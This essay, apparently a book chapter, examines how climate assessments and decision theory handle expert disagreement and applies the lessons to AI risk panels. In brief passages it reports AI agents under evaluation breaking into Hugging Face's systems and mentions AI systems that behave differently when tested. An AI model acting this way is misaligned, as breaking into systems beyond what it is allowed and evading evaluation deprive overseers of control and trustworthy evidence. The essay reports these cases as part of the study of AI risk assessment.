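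The authors ended with a storyline, an account of how events could unfold. In it, ice shelves break up earlier than expected, both instabilities take hold around Antarctica, and Greenland melts faster than models project. The authors wrote that they could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100, and 5 m by 2150. They called this storyline "low-likelihood, high-impact". That label is a little odd, because they gave the storyline no probability and said the processes were too uncertain for one.

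An average would have hidden the disagreement over collapsing ice cliffs. Suppose a model without them projects 0.8 m of sea-level rise and a model with them projects 1.6 m. Neither group of modelers would defend the mean of 1.2 m, and it changes whenever someone reweights the models. Reporting the projections separately means that evidence about cliffs affects only the one that includes them.

Such evidence has begun to arrive. Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability during the 21st century*, simulated the loss of the ice shelf in front of Thwaites, the glacier that worries glaciologists most. They found no runaway collapse of its cliffs this century. Their result does not rule out collapse later or elsewhere, or the first kind of instability. Van de Wal, Nicholls and colleagues (2022), in *A High-End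 Estimate of Sea Level Rise for Practitioners*, had already estimated a high-end rise of 1.6 m by 2100 under very strong warming, below the storyline but well above the likely range. The IPCC's Seventh Assessment is still in preparation.

### When the models share their faults

Expert judgment also changes the IPCC's figures where the physics is less disputed. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, trace how the Fifth Assessment arrived at a warming of 2.6 to 4.8°C by 2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC fitted a bell curve to the results of many climate models and took the middle 90%, which would count as "very likely" on its scale. But it called the range only "likely", which allowed up to a 34% chance that the real warming would fall outside it, instead of 10%.

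They lowered the figure because the models share faults. The models all run on computers too slow to simulate small-scale processes, so they use similar approximations instead, and all are tuned to the climate of the twentieth century. Agreement among forty such models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among forty independent ones would be, and the same is true of economists who read the same papers.

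Thompson and colleagues praise the IPCC for admitting this but dislike that its authors settled on the new figure informally, through discussion during drafting. They want structured elicitation instead, above all for local projections, where the models do worse. In one comparison of combined global and regional models, the pair that best reproduced the North American monsoon did worst on summer rain in the northeastern United States. They cite a Dutch study of toxic gases as a precedent. Researchers cannot test lethal doses on people, so the organizers asked 27 toxicologists to weigh animal experiments against what they knew about human organs. Regulators could use the answers to decide how far homes should be from chemical plants.

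An expert can account for a process that no model includes, but the modelers may have left it out for reasons they still think are sound.

For *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Morgan and Keith asked 16 American scientists for probabilities of several climate variables. Ha-Duong later sorted these same scientists into schools. Morgan and Keith also asked which factors contributed most to the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Many pointed to clouds and water vapor. On variables other than sensitivity, the experts disagreed more than consensus documents usually conveyed.

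Morgan and Keith displayed each scientist's answers separately, in line with Keith's view that one should not combine experts who hold different models. This has proved useful. The Sixth Assessment rates it as virtually certain that climate sensitivity is above 1.5°C. Readers of the 1995 results can therefore set aside the one scientist who was certain it was below that, which they could not do if they had only the average.

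### Does consensus hide disagreement?

The 2007 sea-level range provoked a public argument among the scientists involved. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers policymakers then remember, but that governments also need to know about extreme possibilities that a consensus "may exclude or downplay". James Hansen, a climate scientist who thought his colleagues were too cautious about ice sheets, wrote more strongly about the IPCC and others: "We may rue reticence, if it serves to lock in future disasters" (Hansen, 2007).

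*A closer look at the IPCC report*, a 2008 reply in *Science*, called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the physical science group to understate the danger. The 2007 summary partly supports this reply, because it stated that the range left out rapid changes in ice flow, that larger values could not be excluded, and that nobody understood the processes well enough to give an upper bound.

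Both sides are partly right. The Fourth Assessment disclosed the omission, but "18 to 59 cm" is easier to remember than the qualification. The Sixth Assessment improved on this by including the storyline figures of 2 m and 5 m in the summary for policymakers, where readers can see them as well as the likely range.

The episode also had causes besides a wish to agree. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed participants to find out why the consensus on West Antarctica in the third assessment broke down before the fourth. They concluded that it did so partly because of new findings and partly because of how the IPCC had selected and grouped its authors (abstract in Curry 2012, *On the rapid disintegration of projections*). If so, the same scientists, grouped differently, might have produced a number. An organizer who reports "no consensus" should consider whether that result came from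 the experts' views or from the way they were grouped.

Oppenheimer and colleagues thought consensus mattered less once the IPCC had established the general credibility of climate science. AI assessors cannot assume the same credibility for their field, because experts still dispute whether some of the worst outcomes are possible.

### Mapping the choices

Even a complete account of the risks leaves out what to do about them. The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a way to assess policies in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). Experts would act as mapmakers and governments as navigators. The experts would work out several routes to a goal and each route's costs, side effects and value assumptions. If a route turned out to have unacceptable consequences, people might revise the goal as well as the route.

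One climate plan might rely heavily on nuclear power, another on burning crops and burying the carbon, and a third on using less energy. Someone who fears nuclear accidents and someone who fears hunger could agree on the expected effects of all three and still prefer different plans.

The AI office could do this with its three programs. One map might show that screening DNA orders prevents more deaths per dollar, while income support helps more people. The map would include the number of lost jobs treated as equal to one death and show how the ranking changes with that number, without requiring the experts to choose it.

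Somebody has to choose which policy options an assessment includes, and the way it presents them may offend people. In 2014, governments removed charts from the summary by Edenhofer's working group because the charts grouped countries by income, which suggested who should pay. The calculations can also contain hidden value judgments. For example, the discount rate in a model can make a policy whose benefits come in 2100 look worthless.

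### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the closest AI counterpart to an IPCC report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

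The AI panel's three members would each find their concern under a separate heading, and nobody has averaged them. But the groups overlap. The report lists loss of control under malfunctions, not malicious use, even when it happens because someone deliberately instructs an AI to escape control. The term "systemic risk" also needs a footnote, because the European Union's AI Act uses it to mean something else.

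The chosen definitions settle some disputes in advance. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They call this "active" loss of control and place a "passive" form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really decide, partly under human autonomy. The tax office that cannot return to working without AI would belong under human autonomy. The software engineer's 60% for that scenario and the safety researcher's 5% for "loss of control" would therefore appear in different chapters, which is sensible.

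Narrowing the scope has a similar effect on whole subjects. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves those subjects to other assessments. This change doesn't show that an expert who considers discrimination the most serious harm from AI is wrong, but someone who read only the 2026 edition would not know that experts disagree about this.

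On the risks it does cover, the report often explains why experts disagree. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. Economists disagree about jobs partly because they differ on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. These explanations are close to the sources of disagreement that Koçak and colleagues looked for. The report does not give the number of experts who hold each view.

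Bengio and colleagues report some forecasts by group. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. For the future as a whole, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. All four are described as "plausible", without probabilities. Each has an explanation of how it could happen and a historical parallel. For stalled progress, the parallel is passenger aircraft, whose speed leveled off after 1960.

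More than 100 experts contributed to the report. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback but, unlike governments at the IPCC, had no power to approve the text. The writers had full discretion, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or even of its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The writers therefore don't have to weaken a sentence to get everyone to agree to it. But the disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so readers can't tell which ones a contributor would reject.

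### The United Nations panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that such bodies depend on a fragile balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. The assembly has already excluded military uses from the panel's work, so an expert who worries most about autonomous weapons will not find that concern in its reports, however probable she thinks the harm is.

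The UN Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven domains, from economics to child safety. The panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "not unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. The report records no individual dissents. A first full report is due in 2027, according to a press release by the panel (2026).

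The section on economics shows how hard it is to report disagreement without mixing up questions. The panel writes that forecasts "span an order of magnitude" and lists several:

- AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years.
- AI raises total output by 5% to 7% over ten years.
- In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply.
- The median answer in a large recent elicitation is about 1.2% a year by 2030.

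These are different quantities, over different periods and under different assumptions, so part of the spread would remain even if all the forecasters agreed. The last item is also ambiguous. In the main text, the 1.2% is AI's contribution to productivity growth, but in a footnote it is total productivity growth. If it is AI's contribution, AI alone would make the economy about 6% more productive in five years. If it is total growth, AI contributes only the part above what would have happened anyway, which could be very little.

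According to the same footnote, most of the variation among the experts in that elicitation was within scenarios rather than between them. Experts who assumed the same pace of AI progress still disagreed about its economic effects, so agreement about AI's abilities would leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved.

The two assessments also present similar evidence on jobs differently. The UN Scientific Panel on AI contrasts a 15% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with effects near zero in Danish data, and concludes that institutions make a difference. But the two figures cover different groups of workers as well as different countries. Bengio and colleagues report no relationship between AI and overall employment in either country, and note that other studies found declines among early-career workers. The workers' ages may therefore explain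 much of the contrast, so these figures don't establish whether institutions also matter.

A consensus definition can also hide a choice about how to frame the problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel describes AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them. Someone who thinks companies' decisions are the main cause of harm would want those people in the definition. The objection to the definition is fair, but the panel discusses the companies at length elsewhere, and Salvaggio quotes with approval its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

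In September 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first short brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

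The brief defines loss of control as people having no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI that acts on its own. The Safety Report's definition is stricter, because it requires that control be nearly impossible to regain. An incident that engineers stop within days could therefore meet the brief's definition but not the Safety Report's. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and in September the panel found no assurance that humans can reliably control agents today. Events explain part of this change, but the two documents also use the term differently, even though the same person chaired one and co-chaired the other. An expert who gives a probability of "loss of control" should say which definition she is using.

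### What AI assessors could borrow

| Climate practice | Bengio and colleagues | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governments help set the scope | Yes, through the 2023 summit | Yes, through the General Assembly |
| Governments approve the summary line by line | No | No |
| Fixed scales for likelihood and confidence | No | No |
| Different harms kept side by side | Yes, eight risks in three groups | Yes, seven domains |
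| Scenarios without probabilities | Yes, four for AI progress | A few, mostly economic |
| Policy routes with their value assumptions | No | No |

A shared glossary, starting with "loss of control", would be the easiest thing to add. Fixed scales would also help, especially for confidence, because both AI reports use words such as "likely" and "may" without giving the probabilities they stand for. Other climate practices would be harder to copy.

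Climate assessments can chart the five reasons for concern on one vertical axis because all five risks grow with global temperature, which can be measured. AI risks have no such shared measure. Testing how long a software task an AI can finish gives assessors some evidence about cyberattacks, but mass unemployment also depends on how fast companies adopt AI, and loss of control also depends on what permissions they give it. Assessors could chart the AI panel's three harms in columns, but each column would need its own vertical axis.

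Climate scientists also share their data, so anyone can download temperature records and the output of the main models. AI developers keep much of the evidence to themselves, design most of the safety tests of their own systems, and largely choose what government experts see, as the UN Scientific Panel on AI points out. A confidence scale for AI would have to account for who produced the evidence. Unlike a scale for climate science, it would also have to allow for systems that detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

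Even scientists who disagree about ice cliffs accept the same laws of physics. AI researchers have "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, but Bengio and colleagues describe these as observed regularities that may break down. Scaling laws also predict scores on technical measures, not effects on jobs or security.

AI assessments also need to be produced faster than climate assessments. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would double twelve times in the roughly seven years between IPCC assessments, increasing by a factor of about 4,000. An AI assessment on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems that nobody used any more. The UN panel's brief appeared within months of the incident it discusses, but it was an "advance unedited version", and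 a document produced that fast cannot go through several rounds of review.

Storylines should transfer to AI better than the likelihood scale, because the IPCC developed its sea-level storyline for a similar case, with a disputed mechanism, no precedent to count, and possible consequences too large to leave out. A storyline about AI agents might start from the break-in at Hugging Face and describe, step by step, what more capable agents would have to do to become unstoppable, and which safeguards would have to fail. An economist and a safety researcher could check each step without agreeing on a probability for the whole. But readers may supply their own probability, because a vivid account can make an event seem likely and the label "low-likelihood" can lead people to ignore it, even when the experts have said they don't know how likely it is.

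## How can a decision be made when the views should not be combined?

A government that reads several separate views in an assessment still has to choose a policy. In 1996, *Climatic Change* published a sea-level forecast that combined experts' opinions to give coastal planners a single number. An essay in the same issue argued that most users of such forecasts don't need one.

### The forecast and the objections

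In *The Risk of Sea Level Rise*, Titus and Narayanan broke the calculation into 35 parameters. Twenty climate scientists and glaciologists gave probabilities for the parameters they had studied. Each of 10,000 computer simulations then took all its climate assumptions from one of these experts, its Antarctic assumptions from another and its precipitation assumptions from a third, with every expert weighted equally. The simulations gave a 50% chance that climate change would raise the sea by more than 34 cm by 2100, and a 1% chance that it would raise it by more than a meter. Later research has replaced these figures, but the dispute about how to produce them continues.

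Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, made three objections.

The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. Seven of the eight climate reviewers gave similar ranges for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Titus and Narayanan had also deliberately sought out a group of climatologists who expected very little warming, and the eighth reviewer, Balling, belonged to that group. With equal weights, an eighth of the simulations used his climate assumptions. If they had invited a second climatologist who agreed with him, that share would have risen to two ninths without any new evidence about the atmosphere.

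Keith's second objection is that analysts may average the values of a parameter within a model that the experts share, but should not average the models themselves. Morgan's advice is similar. Titus and Narayanan avoided the crudest version of this mistake, because each simulation took all its assumptions on a subject from one reviewer. But their final probabilities still depended on how many reviewers favored each model.

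The third objection, in Keith's view, is that analysts too often write for "a benevolent world dictator" who will weigh all the costs and benefits of climate policy at once. Such a reader would need a single probability for everything. Since no such reader exists, Keith treats difficulty in combining opinions as a warning to look for a different kind of analysis.

### Who needs one number?

One can check this last claim against four kinds of users whom Titus and Narayanan themselves discuss.

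- **Officials who set emissions policy.** Titus and Narayanan concede that these decisions are unlikely to depend anytime soon on whether a one-meter rise has a 1% or a 15% chance. A low and a high projection, or a storyline like the IPCC's, would be enough.
- **Officials who write land-use rules.** American courts ask only that such rules not be arbitrary, so agencies can usually rely on a best guess.
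- **Engineers.** In Charleston, South Carolina, larger drainage pipes were worth their cost if the chance of a one-foot rise within 40 years was above 30%. The engineers had to know which side of 30% the chance was on, but not its exact value.
- **Courts and tax authorities.** A developer may donate the right to take over some land once the sea rises by a certain amount, and then claim a tax deduction. Somebody has to put a dollar value on that right.

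Keith's claim holds for most of these users, because only the courts and tax authorities strictly need one number.

### Does every choice imply a weighting?

Two of the journal's three reviewers opposed publishing the combined forecast. One of them, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University, wanted the journal to reject the paper unless the combined results were removed. She objected that the forecast depended too much on who was on the panel. She thought Titus and Narayanan should have gone back to the experts for more rounds, and then either stated their own probabilities or reported each expert's results separately.

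Titus and Narayanan accepted that the panel's composition mattered. But most reviewers had covered only their own subject, so separate reporting would have meant about 200 forecasts, one for each combination of reviewers. Users would have had to combine these themselves, probably with equal weights and less accurately. Planners who had no probabilities were already using the middle scenario, which amounts to giving it a probability of 100%. Titus and Narayanan argued that if every choice implies some weighting, it is better to choose the weights openly.

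They are right that leaving out the weights does not make a decision neutral, but a choice usually implies only a range of weights. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a one-foot rise in Charleston at 10% and another puts it at 40%. With a weight of w on the second expert, the combined chance is 10% + w × 30%, which exceeds the 30% needed to justify the larger pipes when w is above two thirds. The engineers can report that the larger pipes make sense for anyone who trusts the second expert more than twice as much as the first. The city council can debate that without anyone claiming to know the correct weight. If both experts had answered above 30%, the weights would not have mattered.

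This calculation requires both experts to be judging the same event, so it would not help with the AI panel's original answers.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Experts who disagree about the risks may still all recommend the same policy. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement spurious unanimity when the experts have conflicting reasons for it, and argues that it should not settle which policy to choose.

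In an invented example, a government considers a subsidy for AI in offices. Expert A thinks the subsidy will probably eliminate most clerical jobs, and would welcome that. Expert B thinks it probably won't, and would be glad if the jobs survived with less drudgery. Both assign a value of 0 to doing nothing.

| | Chance that the jobs go | Value if they go | Value if they stay | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
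| A | 90% | +1 | −1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| B | 10% | −1 | +1 | −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 |
| Average beliefs and values | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both support the subsidy, and each expects to gain 0.8. But whatever happens, one of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 1, so a government that averages their beliefs and their values finds that the subsidy is worth nothing. Their agreement depends on a factual dispute, and once it is settled, one of them will regret having agreed.

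Mongin shows that such cases are common. In the standard theory of rational choice, whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, one can construct a policy that both prefer for opposite reasons. He also describes a related theorem that, under certain technical conditions, a planner who follows this theory can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's values. Under a slightly stronger unanimity requirement, even adopting one person's probabilities or values does not work.

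Mongin argues that when people support something for opposite reasons, their agreement alone gives the government no reason to act, so the government has to form its own view of the disputed facts and values. He does not conclude that it should reject whatever they support.

Agreement on a probability can mislead too. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. Someone then privately asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. A person who drew white will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. A person who drew black will say 90%. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white, so the total is two and the right answer is 100%. Yet the linear and logarithmic pools both give 10%. Mongin, who uses a version of this example,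 notes that the two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. An organizer should therefore let experts compare answers and reasons before counting their agreement as evidence.

### A model of aversion to disagreement

In the subsidy example, A and B have opposite values. In *Disagreement Aversion*, Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022) argue that unanimity can also be spurious among experts who want the same thing. In their example, the head of a company considers a project that could lose 10, break even or gain 10. One expert is certain it will break even. The other thinks a loss and a gain are equally likely. Both put the project's expected value at 0, the same as doing nothing, so a rule that respects unanimity has to treat the project and doing nothing as equally good.

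A cautious manager might still prefer to do nothing, because the first expert could be right that the project can't make a profit and the second could be right that it might well make a loss. Bommier and colleagues propose a method that accounts for this worry. For each outcome, it compares the probabilities the experts assign to doing at least that well, and gives more weight to the lower one.

Suppose the manager gives the lower figure a weight of two thirds. The experts put the chance of at least breaking even at 100% and 50%, so the cautious figure is 67%. They put the chance of gaining 10 at 0% and 50%, so the cautious figure is 17%.

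| | Lose 10 | Break even | Gain 10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Linear pool | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Cautious combination | 33% | 50% | 17% | −1.7 |

The project now looks worse than doing nothing, although neither expert thinks it is.

The method can also recommend more caution than any expert does. Bommier and colleagues give an example in which a government decides how much to cut emissions. One expert is certain that the climate's sensitivity is 1, on the example's simplified scale. The other gives a 60% chance of 1.5 and a 40% chance of 0. The first expert's best level of cuts is 0.5, and the second's is 0.475. With a weight of two thirds on the lower figures, the method recommends cuts of about 0.517, more than either expert advises.

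Bommier and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to defend if it were certain that one of the experts was right, since the government would then know that it was cutting too much. They defend it for cases where the disagreement suggests that nobody understands the subject well and that probably none of the experts is quite right. Forecasts about losing control of AI seem to fit that description.

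This model still combines opinions, and someone has to choose how cautious it should be. It also requires a single ranking of outcomes from worst to best, which the AI panel does not have. The panel can more easily use the paper's practical advice, which is that governments should not leave decisions entirely to expert committees and that each expert should submit a separate assessment, because differences between the assessments are informative even when all the recommendations match.

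### Testing policies instead of beliefs

In robust decision making, a method developed largely at the RAND Corporation, analysts start with a proposed policy and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first agreeing on how likely each future is. They look for the futures in which the policy fails and work out what those have in common. Then they change the policy and test it again. Decision makers can then see which policies do tolerably well in most futures and what they would give up by choosing them.

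The two security specialists who disagreed about DNA screening show how this works. An analyst would find that screening fails in every future where attackers can make the DNA themselves. The office could then add controls on the machines that make DNA and test the two measures together. If the combination works under both specialists' views of the future, the office can adopt it without deciding which specialist is right.

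Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* describes the wider family of such methods, which rely on several models and on discussion among experts, officials and the public. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* recommends a similar approach when people disagree about what the problem is. Models can then help them find actions worth examining further and see the trade-offs among those actions.

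The choice of which futures to simulate can reintroduce the weights unnoticed. Suppose a policy works if AI progress is slow and fails if progress is fast. If half the simulated futures have slow progress, the analyst will report that the policy works in 50% of futures. If a colleague includes more futures with fast progress, the figure might fall to 20%. Neither percentage is a probability, but readers will probably treat it as one. An article in Eos, an earth and space science magazine, describes a similar criticism of a water-planning method that its users call "scenario-neutral". The method treats all combinations of factors as equally likely, and the choice of ranges for those factors is itself an assumption.

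### Rival framings of a river

Analysts can also vary the definition of success. *Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017) does this for the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The reservoirs generate electricity, supply farms with water and protect Hanoi from floods. These goals conflict because a full reservoir generates more electricity but has no room for floodwater.

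All four of their framings included the three goals, but they measured success differently:

1. The worst result among 50 simulated periods of 20 years each.
2. The result that only the worst 1% of 1,000 simulated years fall below.
3. The average result over 1,000 years, except for floods, which kept the measure from the second framing.
4. The same as the third, plus a penalty for electricity production that varies a lot from year to year.

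Quinn and colleagues used a computer to search for the best ways to operate the reservoirs under each framing. They then scored every solution by the measures of all four framings, using both the original simulated river flows and a new set 100 times as large.

The first framing was meant to be the most cautious, but it favored electricity over flood protection. The agriculture ministry wanted conservative policies, especially on floods, so the penalty for high water rose very steeply as the river approached the top of Hanoi's dikes. Even so, several of the solutions would have let a once-in-a-century flood rise above the dikes.

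The mistake was to average damage over 20 years before looking for the worst period. A river that does 1 unit of damage every year has an average of 1, and so does a river that does none for 19 years and 20 units in the last. The average is therefore the same for a recurring nuisance and a catastrophe. The worst case also depended on the number of simulations, because a larger set nearly always contains a worse flood.

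The second framing was based on the highest water level in each year. Its solutions did protect Hanoi from the once-in-a-century flood, but they produced less electricity. Solutions from the third and fourth framings looked safe in the original simulations but did worse against floods in the new ones.

An official who cared only about floods would probably have chosen the first framing, and would have noticed the mistake only after seeing its solutions scored another way. AI panels could try the same check. If the safety researcher wants to minimize the average number of incidents per year, the office could test how well the resulting policy would handle one very large incident.

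The study is less informative about people who reject each other's goals. The analysts wrote all four framings, with information from Vietnamese ministries, and every framing used the same model of the river. AI policy has no comparable model that could simulate thousands of years of an economy with advanced AI.

### Several worldviews, several sets of criteria

Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, address cases in which people disagree about the nature of the problem as well as the solution. They point out that most policy analysis tools compare choices within a single framing. They apply robust decision making to a standard test problem in which a town benefits from activities that pollute a lake, and too much pollution can damage the lake for a long time. Their analysis includes three worldviews from social theory instead of one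 official view of what matters. They aim to find policies that people with different worldviews could discuss, and perhaps accept, without first adopting a common one.

A demonstration on an imaginary lake can't show that real opponents would accept the result. The people in a dispute may also not see their own views in worldviews taken from a theory. An AI office would do better to first ask its panelists what worries them, then build the models around their answers.

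Multicriteria mapping does begin with the participants. Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer tried it on a genetically modified crop in Britain, as they describe in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001). Twelve people from different sides of the debate compared several ways of growing oilseed rape, including organic farming and genetically modified crops under various controls. In individual interviews, they

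- added any options they thought were missing,
- chose their own criteria,
- scored each option on each criterion twice, once on optimistic and once on pessimistic assumptions, and
- gave each criterion a weight.

A participant's result for an option is the weighted sum of its scores, given as a range from pessimistic to optimistic. The researchers displayed each person's ranges separately instead of averaging them into one ranking. The participants' criteria went well beyond the official risk assessment, and the rankings depended heavily on each person's assumptions.

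The ranges would be useful to an AI panel because they show how firm each member's preference is. If the security specialist gives safety testing a range of 5 to 9 and staged release a range of 4 to 6, she can't be sure which is better even by her own criteria, so she might accept staged release without much reluctance. But twelve people are too few to show how common each view is, and someone still has to choose a policy after the views are mapped.

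### Choosing by regret

One way to choose without probabilities is to compare regrets. A policy's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any available policy could have achieved. Suppose the AI office considers three policies: safety testing, insurance for lost wages, and staged release, which makes a new AI system available to a few users first and to others later. Analysts estimate the benefit of each policy as seen by someone worried about misuse, someone worried about jobs, and someone worried about control. The figures are invented.

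| Policy | Misuse | Labor | Control | Average benefit | Regrets | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 7 | 1 | 6 | 4.7 | 0, 7, 0 | 7 |
| Wage insurance | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.7 | 7, 0, 6 | 7 |
| Staged release | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 | 2, 4, 1 | 4 |

Testing and staged release have the same average benefit. Staged release has the smallest worst-case regret because it is close to the best policy in every column, though it is not the first choice in any of them. If the three experts voted, testing would beat staged release by two to one.

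Regret has an advantage over averaging when the panel's composition is arbitrary, as Paté-Cornell complained it was in the sea-level forecast. If a second safety researcher joined with the same scores as the first, testing would have the better average score, 5 to 4.75. The worst regret for each option would stay the same, because the second researcher's regrets would only duplicate the first's.

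However, the regrets in the table are comparable only if one point of benefit means the same thing in every column. Suppose the economist argues that a point in the labor column should count double, because it represents twice as many people. The labor scores become 2, 16 and 8. The worst regret is then 8 for staged release and 7 for wage insurance, so the office would choose wage insurance. The decision changes even though everyone still holds the same view of what the policies would do. The office therefore has to judge how a lost job compares with a death, which is the same question of value it faced when it listed its objectives.

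Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose someone proposes an emergency shutdown team with benefits of 0, 0 and 13. The best possible result for control rises from 6 to 13, so with the original labor scores, the worst regret of staged release rises to 8. Testing still has a worst regret of 7, which is now the smallest. The team has a worst regret of 8, so the office would not choose it, but proposing it changes the choice from staged release to testing.

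The office can avoid the common scale by asking each expert for the minimum score a policy must get in their own column. If each expert says 4, only staged release passes. This works as long as the experts set their minimums before seeing the scores. Otherwise the economist could demand a 5 and veto everything except wage insurance, which the other two would reject.

### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

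The panelists may all accept staged release after seeing the table. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, people may agree to protect endangered species for different reasons. Some feel an obligation to nature, some believe ecosystems depend on the species, and others think a rare plant might yield a medicine.

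In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI, arguing that people who work on its immediate harms and people who work on its long-term dangers can cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own perspectives. By Mongin's definition, though, any agreement between people with different reasons is spurious. Whether that should count against an agreement depends on how the reasons differ.

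The case against the agreement is strongest when the agreement rests on contradictory forecasts, as it does with the office subsidy. The office can detect this by asking each supporter, "Would you still want this policy if the others were right about the facts?" If A used B's probability of 10%, A's expected value for the subsidy would fall from 0.8 to −0.8, and B's would fall by the same amount if B used A's probability of 90%. Each supports the subsidy only because they think the other is mistaken, so the government should find out more about clerical jobs before it spends money.

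The case for overriding an agreement is weaker when people agree on the facts and differ only in their values. Mongin describes a bridge that is certain to end a poor country's traditional way of life and to make life more convenient for its people. The "cynics" like the first effect and dislike the second, while the "sentimentalists" have the opposite preferences. Suppose each group values the effect it likes at +3 and the one it dislikes at −1. The bridge is then worth 2 to each group. Mongin thinks their agreement does not oblige an outsider to support the bridge, because the outsider still has to decide whether the end of the old way of life is good or bad. That is true if the outsider wants to know what would be best. But neither group is mistaken about what the bridge will do, and both will still be glad of it afterward. A government that answers to these two groups would need a strong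 reason to refuse, such as harm to people in neither group.

The objection hardly applies to staged release, because the panelists' reasons are compatible. The specialist wants time to catch misuse, the economist wants time for workers to adjust, and the researcher wants time to test whether people can still control the system. If the specialist accepted all of the economist's views about jobs, she would have another reason to support the policy.

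Such an agreement can still break down over details. The specialist might need three weeks at each stage to look for misuse, while the economist thinks workers need three years. Before announcing the policy, the office should ask each panelist how long a stage should last and what would justify moving to the next one. If their answers differ that much, they have been supporting different policies under one name, and the office should give each version its own row in the table.
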